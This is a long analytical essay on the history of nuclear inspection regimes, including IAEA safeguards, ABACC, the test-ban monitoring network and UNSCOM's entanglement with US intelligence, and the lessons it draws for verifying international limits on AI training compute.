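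The IAEA also gave host states a lot of control over inspections. Under rules its Board approved in 1961, a government could reject any individual inspector, and it got at least a week's notice of routine visits. It chose the inspectors' routes and could send its own officials with them. It had the right to hear the results and dispute them before the Board. The inspectors had to be full-time IAEA staff, not officials on loan from a national government. These concessions made the inspections less threatening, but the week's notice also gave governments time to hide things.

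Japan was the first country to transfer inspection from the United States to the IAEA. It had asked for IAEA inspection as early as 1958, and in September 1963 it signed an agreement with the United States and the agency covering two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and test facilities. Under the agreement's text ("The World and Japan" Database, 1963), the United States suspended its own inspection rights rather than giving them up, and only for items on an agreed list. It could presumably use them again if an item came off the list. According to a mid-1960s hearing of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the United States and six other countries changed their agreements in a single year to allow similar transfers.

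In the IAEA's early years, the Soviet Union helped India obstruct the agency's inspections. In June 1963 the Soviet ambassador startled the Board by announcing that his government had always considered inspections the agency's most important task. Fischer suggests that the reversal came partly from better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis and partly from Moscow's regret at having helped China towards a bomb, but he thinks the main reason was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear industry. The Soviet Union wanted West Germany inspected, even though it still didn't trust the United States.

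With both superpowers supporting it, the system grew quickly. In mid-1964 the IAEA had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors, and six years later it had approved agreements with 32 states covering 78 reactors.

Western Europe remained an exception. In 1957 six countries, including France and West Germany, had founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which had its own inspectors. A 1958 agreement with the United States let Euratom check the American supplies its members received. Sterling Cole, the American who ran the IAEA, protested to Eisenhower, and the US representative on its Board warned that the agency might not survive. But the State Department cared more about European unity. For almost twenty years most of Western Europe had no IAEA inspections.

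Moscow saw this as West Germany's allies vouching for West Germany. Fischer considers that the agreement's worst consequence, because it removed the Soviet Union's incentive to help build up the IAEA's system.

### A treaty that inspects some states and not others

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, made the inequality permanent. It recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member must renounce nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. The five don't have to accept inspections. Their main obligation in return is to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

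West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their American competitors escaped both. In December 1967 President Johnson tried to reassure them by offering to open all American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer. The United States had already opened four reactors to the agency for practice in 1962, and in 1967 ten IAEA inspectors had tested their methods at a spent-fuel reprocessing plant in New York State.

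The American offer addressed only part of the complaint. It meant that the IAEA could inspect American companies too, which helped politically in Bonn and Tokyo. But the formal agreement took effect only in 1980, and the IAEA has used it at just a few sites at a time. The agency has little reason to spend scarce money looking for secret bomb-making in a country that is allowed to make bombs. The United States also decides which sites are eligible and can withdraw them. The offer therefore exposed American companies to some of the inconvenience of inspection but did not limit American weapons.

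An equivalent offer on AI could be worth more. If an agreement limited the size of training runs in every country, including the United States, inspectors in an American data centre would be checking a promise the United States had actually made.

The industrial countries also negotiated less intrusive inspections. Under the NPT system, routine visits were limited to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. Euratom's members wanted to limit the IAEA further, to spot-checking Euratom's own inspectors. The IAEA refused, and in 1973 it agreed with Euratom that both would inspect. Japan then insisted on equivalent treatment, and got it on condition that it built a national inspection system as good as Euratom's. Fischer, who knew the negotiations from the inside, says that the official technical justification for these special terms was "a convenient fiction" and that their purpose was to get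 West Germany and Japan to ratify the treaty. The terms achieved that purpose, but slowly, and the European and Japanese agreements did not take effect until 1977.

Under these limits, inspectors concentrated on accounting for material at the sites that governments had declared. In 1991 the world learned that they had missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running elsewhere. The system's designers had known that secret plants were possible but expected intelligence agencies to find them.

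India has never joined the NPT. It argues that the treaty is discriminatory because it lets five countries keep their arsenals while policing everyone else. India had also resisted IAEA inspection from the start, and in 1958 it proposed that the agency not set up a safeguards division. But it did not object in 1963 when the Board extended inspections to large reactors. Fischer suggests this may have been because Canada and the United States were selling India reactors of that size.

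India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which it described as peaceful, and tested weapons in 1998. A government that wanted the bomb would have had to reject the treaty anyway, so the complaint about discrimination is hard to accept as India's only reason for refusing. After a nuclear deal with the United States, India agreed in 2008 to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection. It chose which ones, kept its military plants closed and gained access to foreign reactors and fuel. It had therefore accepted the same inspectors on terms close to those of the five recognised powers. That fits India's claim that it objected to its inferior status, but it also fits a government that wanted to keep its weapons and held out for good terms. Neither explanation depends much on distrust of the IAEA's inspectors.

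### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil also stayed outside the NPT for decades, and under military rule both worked on enriching uranium, which can produce fuel or bomb material. American pressure had little effect on Brazil. In the 1970s West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight power reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. President Carter sent his vice-president to Bonn and his deputy secretary of state to Brasília to stop the deal, and both failed. Fischer notes that the Brazilian government's prestige was at stake.

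After civilians returned to power in Brazil and Argentina in the 1980s, their presidents began to visit each other's nuclear sites, including enrichment plants that had once been secret. In 1991 the two governments created their own inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Each government appoints two of the four members of its governing commission, and the top staff posts alternate between the two countries. Both governments declare their nuclear material to ABACC, which sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants.

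Most of these inspectors are specialists who work for their own country's nuclear institutions between missions. The IAEA bans inspectors on loan from governments because they might serve their own country's interests. ABACC uses them largely because of those national ties. Argentina trusts a report on a Brazilian plant more when an Argentine engineer wrote it, and Brazil can tolerate the visit because its own engineers will soon inspect plants in Argentina. Reciprocity also discourages unreasonable demands, since each side can demand whatever the other does.

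Mutual inspection reassured Argentina and Brazil but not necessarily anyone else, because two friendly governments might agree to overlook each other's violations. In December 1991 they signed a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which the IAEA also inspects. The two agencies coordinate their visits but must each reach their own conclusions. Fischer thought nobody doubted the political value of "neighbours watching over neighbours", but he still wanted the IAEA to be able to make sure that regional inspectors were doing their job. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

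ABACC is weaker evidence that mutual inspection can create trust between enemies. The presidential visits came before it, and neither Argentina nor Brazil had a nuclear weapon to give up. Their nuclear technology was also at roughly the same level, so neither had much more to lose than the other from visits. The United States and China would start with far less trust, and each would have more valuable secrets in its data centres.

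Brazil has been less willing to accept the IAEA's newer powers. After the discoveries in Iraq, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. A country that signs it has to declare more of its nuclear research and manufacturing, and inspectors can visit more places at shorter notice. Signing is voluntary. Fischer predicted that year that Argentina and Brazil might soon accept it, but neither had signed by the start of 2025, although the protocol was in force in about 140 countries. (Iran, which had applied it provisionally, stopped in 2021 during its dispute with the agency.)

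Brazil's stated reason is the imbalance in the treaty. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. It has practical reasons too. In 2004 it kept IAEA inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it was protecting their design. The two sides eventually agreed on a way to inspect the plant without fully exposing the machines. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which the NPT allows but which raises difficult questions about how to inspect the fuel.

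Brazil does allow inspections, and Argentine and IAEA inspectors have been visiting its plants for three decades. But it has had less reason to accept the protocol since 2011, when the main nuclear exporters decided that a regional system such as ABACC could temporarily substitute for it when a country wanted to buy enrichment or reprocessing technology.

### Which changes made a difference

Moving inspections from the United States to the IAEA mattered most for countries that would never have admitted Americans. In 1966 Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to accept full IAEA inspection if West Germany did the same. Soviet allies are unlikely to have made that offer for American inspectors. Japan later set a similar condition of equal treatment when it demanded the same terms as Euratom. Governments seem to have compared their obligations mainly with those of a particular rival or competitor,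 so an inspectorate might win over many countries without treating them all equally.

The United States kept some of its power under the international system. It persuaded its customers to accept the IAEA while they still depended on American fuel. Miller, a reviewer in an H-Diplo roundtable (2024), thought that even a book about American leadership of the non-proliferation regime had understated the role of coercion. The IAEA has also relied on American intelligence. American satellites revealed two undeclared nuclear facilities in North Korea, and Fischer wanted the agency to get such information from more countries to protect itself against disinformation.

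The exemption for the nuclear powers is the grievance that changing the inspectors could not remove. Most countries still joined the NPT, but the exemption gave India a principled argument for staying out and Brazil one for refusing the Additional Protocol. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would face the same complaint if it exempted American data centres, and the complaint could return whenever its inspectors needed new powers, as it did with Brazil.

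## The nuclear test ban: national intelligence or shared data

IAEA inspectors mostly check nuclear material that governments have declared. A ban on nuclear tests is harder to verify because a secret test could happen anywhere and would be over in a moment. Negotiators argued about how to verify a ban for more than thirty years. In the early 1960s they disagreed about how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would have to allow, and in the 1990s about whether American intelligence should count as evidence.

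### Three inspections or seven

Seismologists in the early 1960s couldn't always tell a distant underground nuclear explosion from a small earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Under its draft treaty of August 1962, an international commission would choose the inspectors. The Soviet Union replied that each country's own instruments were good enough.

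The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained in a letter of February 1963 how the United States had arrived at the number of inspections it wanted (Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists thought that at most 60 tremors a year in their country would remain unidentified. American scientists expected more, perhaps 100. The United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, or between 12 and 20 a year. It then reduced its demand to between eight and ten because instruments had improved. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three.

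Khrushchev thought the Americans had already agreed to roughly his number. He wrote in December 1962 that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four inspections might be enough. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Dean had an obvious reason to deny making an unauthorised concession, but his letter also suggests how the confusion could have arisen. Kuznetsov remembered him asking for a "small" number of inspections, and Dean said what he meant by small only after that.

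By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections and Moscow was still offering three (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). If one of 60 unidentified tremors was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 5% chance of finding it and seven would have a 12% chance. Either quota would therefore have depended on seismologists picking out the most suspicious tremors. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The figure of seven didn't follow from Washington's one-in-five rule, even using the Soviet count of tremors.

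The two sides also disagreed over who would decide whether an inspection took place, though the dispute over the number of inspections obscured this. Dean wanted inspections that the Soviet Union had to accept, whereas Kuznetsov spoke of inspections by invitation. Khrushchev worried that inspectors would spy on the way to a site. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions during the journey and said the Soviet Union should have the same right to inspect American territory. But he also wanted access to places that rarely had earthquakes, where a tremor would be more suspicious, and he admitted that one of these places might be next to a sensitive military site.

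The Soviet fear of spying may have been sincere, but Moscow also used inspection as a bargaining chip. It had accepted the principle, rejected it in November 1961 and accepted it again a year later. Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspections were unnecessary and that he was offering them only to get an agreement.

The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed underground tests to continue, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection. A similar compromise on AI might limit the construction of very large data centres, which satellites can see, but not what companies do inside them.

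### Who collects the evidence and who judges it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It created a common monitoring network, the International Monitoring System. The planned stations, as listed in Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history of the negotiations from a British disarmament institute, are:

| Type of station | Number | What it detects |
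|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Ground movements, with data sent continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Ground movements, with data sent on request |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations also radioactive gases |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

Host countries own and run these 321 stations. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which must give every member equal access to all the data, including the raw measurements. If a member asks, the centre must also explain how it analysed them. But its staff can't say whether a country has broken the treaty, according to the American legal analysis reproduced in FAS's *Article IV*. Member governments decide that for themselves.

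Governments can also use "national technical means", which include their own satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. Any member can request an on-site inspection using data from the network, evidence from its own technical means or both. It must submit all the data behind the request. The accused government has 72 hours to explain itself. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and at least 30 of its members have to vote in favour for the inspection to go ahead. Inspectors would then arrive within six days of the request.

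The United States could therefore start the process but couldn't control the result. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on the Council, so an American request backed by all ten would still need 20 votes from other regions. The accused government can protect sensitive places that have nothing to do with testing, but it must try to prove its compliance in some other way. If the Council considers a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for it.

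### The dispute over national intelligence

China and Pakistan wanted to exclude national intelligence altogether because few countries could collect it and the others couldn't check it. China's negotiator, Sha Zukang, said that using it would put most members in "an extremely unequal position". Pakistan's foreign minister warned that it could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". They also feared that a treaty allowing one kind of intelligence would make spying more respectable, and Western countries were better at spying.

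Many developing countries took a more moderate view. In 1995 the G-21, a group of non-aligned states in the negotiations, said that inspection decisions should rely on data from the common network. But most of its members mainly wanted to prevent abuse, and several would have accepted national intelligence if the network's data supported it.

The United States replied that a cheating country could work out what the common network would detect and plan a smaller or better-hidden explosion, but couldn't be as sure what American intelligence would detect. Washington also had a domestic reason, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to tell the Senate that the treaty was verifiable unless it clearly allowed them to use their own evidence.

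In one of several attempts at compromise that Acronym describes, Australia proposed that an inspection based on network data should go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council objected, while one based only on national intelligence should need two-thirds in favour. The United States rejected any such distinction and called the issue a "treaty breaker".

The treaty's final text allows evidence that states gather themselves, if they obtain it in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", including respect for sovereignty. Russia took this to exclude espionage. According to the American analysis, the mention of sovereignty added no new restriction.

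China accepted the wording and then concentrated on the voting rule. The United States first wanted inspections to go ahead unless a majority of the Council objected, but later accepted a draft that required a majority in favour, or 26 votes. China wanted two-thirds, or 34. In August 1996, after China said it couldn't sign otherwise, the United States agreed to 30. The higher threshold made it harder for the United States to get an inspection based on its own intelligence, which China had failed to exclude.

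China's motives are hard to separate. China and Pakistan had proposed giving the common network its own satellites, which most countries refused to pay for. A government that only wanted to avoid detection would have had little reason to propose this. But China was still testing nuclear weapons in 1995, and it wanted a high voting threshold for approving inspections, whatever the evidence behind a request. Russia, India and Israel also wanted strict limits on inspections. Israel was close to the United States, so distrust of Washington can't explain all of this resistance.

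### An American accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur, its main test site, on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km away, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, he also said that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber.

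The Kazakh station belongs to the common network, so other countries could examine the signal. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the signal was consistent with an explosion. Because it was weak and came from a single station, he couldn't confirm or rule out a test. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), said it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and these events were far smaller.

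China denied the accusation and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The United States had threatened to resume testing a few months earlier. By Kydd's reasoning, the Norwegian doubts should carry more weight than the American accusation, because Norway is an American ally and had no obvious reason to protect China.

The shared data allowed outsiders to challenge the American claim, but didn't rule out a Chinese test. For explosions this small, other governments have to rely on American intelligence or remain undecided. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

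Even above 500 tonnes, a country needs seismologists to make much use of the raw data. The Vienna centre gives members its standard analyses at no extra charge, but it won't say who is guilty, so a government without its own experts has to ask someone else. It can ask Norwegians instead of Americans, which is a real improvement on having only Washington's word, but it still depends on a country with more expertise.

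Money also gives some members more influence, because contributions to the budget, along with expertise, are among the criteria for filling at least a third of the Council seats in each region. Members share the costs according to the United Nations scale, under which richer countries pay more. Late payments can weaken the whole network. In August 2026 the European Union expressed concern about the organisation's frozen budget and urged members to pay what they owed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*.

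### A working network without a treaty in force

By the end of August 2026, 188 states had signed the test ban treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026). The treaty still isn't in force because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology must ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

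The monitoring network operates anyway, under a preparatory commission. According to the CTBTO, about 90% of its 337 planned stations and laboratories were working in 2019. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945, but the network can't be the only reason for the decline, because the United States stopped testing in 1992, before the treaty existed.

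The treaty is not in force, partly because the United States hasn't ratified it. Until it is, there is no Executive Council and nobody can request an inspection, so the United States can't use the treaty to get inspectors into Lop Nur.

The treaty's failure to enter into force is weak evidence that countries distrust its monitoring, because any one of the 44 countries that must ratify it can block it for any reason. India, for example, wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date.

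### What would work for compute

China couldn't stop the Lop Nur seismic signal from reaching Kazakhstan, but records of what chips are doing stay in the data centre unless the operator hands them over. Location checks are a little closer to seismic monitoring because they work from abroad, but a government could hide a cluster from them by disconnecting its chips.

Governments would also find compute records easier to falsify than readings of a nuclear test. Many stations detect a large explosion, so if a country altered its own readings, they would conflict with those of its neighbours. Workload records usually come from one operator, although electricity use could provide a rough check.

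The test ban's policy of giving every member all the data would be especially hard to copy in a compute agreement. Raw seismic data mostly reveal earthquakes, and scientists were already exchanging them before the treaty. Raw workload records could reveal a company's or an army's secrets to 179 governments, so the agreement would need some form of shared custody with tighter limits on access. Daley warns that even a series of brief compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that future AI systems could extract more from old data. He wants inspected countries to be able to check what a verifier has collected, kept and passed on, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

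The treaty's inspection timetable would also be too slow for AI. Inspectors may still find radioactive traces several days after an underground explosion, but a company could erase its records or copy a finished model to another country before they arrived.

The rules for handling accusations would be easier to adapt. An AI agreement could let the United States use its own intelligence to request an inspection, but require it to show the evidence to a council and win votes from countries that are not its allies. American agencies would sometimes withhold evidence to protect their sources, so some violations would go unpunished, but other countries would have a reason to take the remaining accusations more seriously.

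Governments could also start testing the methods before agreeing on a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the test-ban network. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long process. He suggests short, repeated trials of what monitoring systems can detect and what they reveal. These could begin separately in each country or through unofficial contacts.

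## Iraq and Iran: inspectors accused of spying

During the test ban negotiations, China and Pakistan warned that accepting national intelligence as evidence would make spying more respectable. In the same years, American intelligence agencies were using a UN inspection body in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Newspapers revealed this in early 1999, and the body never worked in Iraq again. Iran now accuses the IAEA of similar spying, with much weaker evidence.

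### UNSCOM and what Iraq hid from it

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 km. UNSCOM was to find these weapons, supervise their destruction and then monitor Iraqi industry to make sure Iraq didn't rebuild them. The IAEA had the same task for nuclear weapons. The UN's oil embargo would last until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed.

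UNSCOM could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, but it had few resources of its own. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and often kept paying their salaries. They also gave it intelligence, and the United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq on its behalf. More than 40 countries helped, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), but very few could photograph Iraq from above or intercept its radio traffic.

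By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a factory where Iraq had made anthrax and botulinum toxin.

Iraq obstructed this work from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons, so it couldn't later prove they were gone. It denied having made biological weapons until July 1995, by which time UNSCOM had traced its imports of the material used to grow bacteria. It admitted filling bombs and missiles with biological agents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August.

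UNSCOM therefore began to investigate who was moving documents and equipment ahead of its inspectors. It concluded that the security units responsible also protected Saddam. A US official told the Washington Post that the organisation behind the concealment and the one protecting Saddam were "one and the same", so intelligence that could help inspectors find hidden weapons could also help someone find Saddam.

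### Two eavesdropping operations

UNSCOM's leaders knew about the first operation, code-named Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to pick up the low-powered radios that Iraqi units used when hiding things. UNSCOM risked being discovered, but Washington decided which results it could see. In September 1996 UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three "special collection missions" since January and had been denied the data. Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in the Washington Post on 6 January 1999.

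Gellman also reported that advisers to the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, considered the operation a violation of UNSCOM's mandate. These advisers had a motive for talking to the press, since some admitted that Annan wanted Ekeus's successor, the Australian Richard Butler, to resign. Annan's spokesman distanced him from these "so-called confidants" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). But American and UN officials soon confirmed the main facts. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest guards for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed.

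The second operation was worse for UNSCOM because it served no inspection purpose. UNSCOM's monitoring system, which included video cameras, grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the cameras' tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported on 2 March that the American technicians who built these relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden extra antennas inside them.

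The antennas intercepted microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Microwave links send a narrow beam from one tower to the next. Aircraft and satellites struggle to pick up this beam, but a relay station close to the right tower could. The antennas collected mostly ordinary military traffic. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps.

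American officials said they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control and decided they were unlikely to be discovered. They already had access to intelligence from Shake the Tree, but one official said they "did not want to rely on a multinational body" that might change how it operated. They told neither Ekeus nor Butler, but according to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both men, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere.

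Butler had responded to the January reports by saying, "Are we spies? Absolutely not!" He said he had never approved help for any government's own purposes. After the March report his spokesman said he knew nothing about the matter, but Gellman quoted him as saying privately that, if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". Ekeus didn't believe it, because the relays stood in the open and Iraqi agents often took them apart, and he thought the agents would have noticed anything suspicious.

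The US government's account changed as more came out. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that officials first acknowledged receiving information from inspectors but called it a byproduct of the search for weapons. They denied using UNSCOM to try to overthrow Saddam. In late February, after the former inspector Scott Ritter accused the United States of placing spies in inspection teams, a State Department spokesman said that such charges could only serve Iraqi propaganda. A week later, when Gellman asked about the relays, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat their categorical denials.

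The existence of Shake the Tree is therefore well established, although its full purpose is not. The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials and classified documents, but Gellman described the equipment and the people in detail, and Washington did not deny his account. Press reports summarised by the Arms Control Association also claimed that intelligence gathered through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. This is plausible because some of the targets belonged to security units UNSCOM had studied, but officials did not confirm it.

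For years, Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, and it was partly right. It had also claimed to have nothing left to hide while still withholding records and blocking inspectors. This obstruction gave UNSCOM a reason to work more closely with intelligence agencies, which made Iraq's accusation more accurate.

UNSCOM's staff left Iraq just before the December bombing. The revelations came after that, and they made it much harder to argue for sending UNSCOM back.

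### What UNMOVIC changed

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new commission kept UNSCOM's powers but differed mainly in who worked for it, who paid for it and how it dealt with intelligence agencies.

UN Security Council Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants, recruited from as many parts of the world as possible. Under the UN Charter, international civil servants may not take instructions from any government. The UN paid their salaries out of Iraqi oil revenue that it controlled, so inspectors no longer depended on their home governments for pay. These changes made it harder for a government to place its own people in the teams, but they did not make it impossible for an inspector to spy.

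UNSCOM had borrowed staff from governments because the people who understood missiles or biological weapons mostly worked for governments that had made them. UNMOVIC had to recruit and train its own experts, which took time. Compute verification would face the same problem, since many of the engineers who know AI chips best work for American companies.

A UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador, Celso Amorim, recommended that governments be allowed to tell inspectors where to look, but that inspectors not collect intelligence for them in return. Hans Blix, the Swedish chairman of UNMOVIC and a former head of the IAEA, adopted this rule. It removed the kind of exchange that had compromised UNSCOM, but it also gave intelligence agencies less reason to help, and governments could still choose which tips to pass on.

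Blix also wanted to avoid embarrassing Iraq unnecessarily. But his plan kept inspections without notice (Rice, 2000, *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*).

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC's inspectors for almost three years. If its only objection had been American control of UNSCOM, it should have been more willing to accept the new body. But it had other reasons to wait. RFE/RL (2000) reported that Iraq had reopened Baghdad's airport, restored some diplomatic ties and was trying to weaken the sanctions. The United States could also veto any decision to lift them, so even a favourable report from Blix might have gained Iraq little. Iraq accepted inspections in September 2002, under threat of an American invasion.

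The inspectors worked in Iraq from late November 2002 until March 2003 and carried out more than 700 inspections. They found that one type of Iraqi missile exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. They found no chemical or biological weapons ready for use. Blix later said that inspectors had found something relevant at only three of the sites suggested by intelligence agencies, but no weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA, which was checking the nuclear claims, found that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged.

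The inspectors' independence mattered because they could test American claims as well as Iraqi ones. Blix also began to use other countries' aircraft, including French reconnaissance planes, which gave UNMOVIC a second source of pictures alongside the American U-2s.

Even after the reforms, Saddam accused the inspectors in January 2003 of doing "pure intelligence work" because they were asking for the names of Iraqi scientists. His accusation may have been tactical, but a list of scientists would have been useful to both an honest inspector and a foreign army.

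France, Germany and Russia gave the inspectors' reports more weight and used them to argue for more inspections instead of war. The United States invaded anyway. Its own investigators, eventually led by Duelfer, later concluded that Iraq no longer had stockpiles of banned weapons. UNMOVIC's reforms had helped make it a more reliable verifier, but they did not protect Iraq from a powerful government that rejected the inspectors' findings.

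### Iran and the IAEA since 2025

The IAEA uses full-time staff, so Iran's dispute with the agency is mainly about the intelligence the agency receives and the information it sends out. Iran, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has enriched uranium to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb. Before June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of this material.

Some of the IAEA's questions came from material supplied by Israeli intelligence. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and Israel shared parts of it with the agency. IAEA inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. Iran dismissed the findings as the product of "fabricated Israeli intelligence" and suggested that someone had planted the traces, according to Ynet's *Iran denies IAEA claims of undeclared nuclear activity, blames Israel for ‘sabotage’*.

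The agency's samples are much better evidence than the Israeli documents, because its staff collected them in Iran and laboratories could test them. They are stronger evidence against the charge of forgery than against the charge of selective enforcement. Israel helped decide which Iranian sites came under suspicion, yet it has never joined the treaty and the IAEA cannot inspect its weapons programme.

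The dispute led to an almost complete halt in inspections after the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025. The table follows the agency's account in its November report, using the Persian version in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds that Iran has failed to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities |
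| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States attacks three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stops its inspections and then withdraws its inspectors for safety reasons |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on procedures for inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The Board asks for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran declares the Cairo agreement void |
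| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack Iran again |
| 17 June 2026 | The American and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum that envisages diluting Iran's enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. President Trump declares it over on 8 July |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board decides to report Iran's non-compliance to the UN Security Council |

Iran's July 2025 law required the approval of its Supreme National Security Council for inspections. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that no government can suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. Iran argued in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally unenforceable and practically impossible.

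### Did information reach Iran's enemies?

Iran began accusing Grossi of working with Israel before the bombing started. In early June 2025, its state media said that stolen Israeli documents proved the accusation. Sources told the Fars news agency that Israel had secretly received Iran's confidential letters to the IAEA, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*.

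The documents that Iran released were much less damaging than this. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* reports that they included an Israeli diplomat's meetings with Grossi and a request for an urgent meeting in May 2016. Grossi did not run the IAEA then. He was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, where diplomats meet constantly. The Jerusalem Post judged that the papers did not support the accusation. The newspaper is Israeli and obviously sympathizes with Israel in the dispute, but Iran has not published anything that shows an inspector handing over secret information. Iran's intelligence minister later claimed that Israel had spied on Grossi, which doesn't fit well with the claim that Grossi was willingly telling Israel everything.

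In June 2025 IAEA director Grossi said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, as Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* reported. If he is right, the agency did have trouble keeping secrets, but the known leak was to Iran itself.

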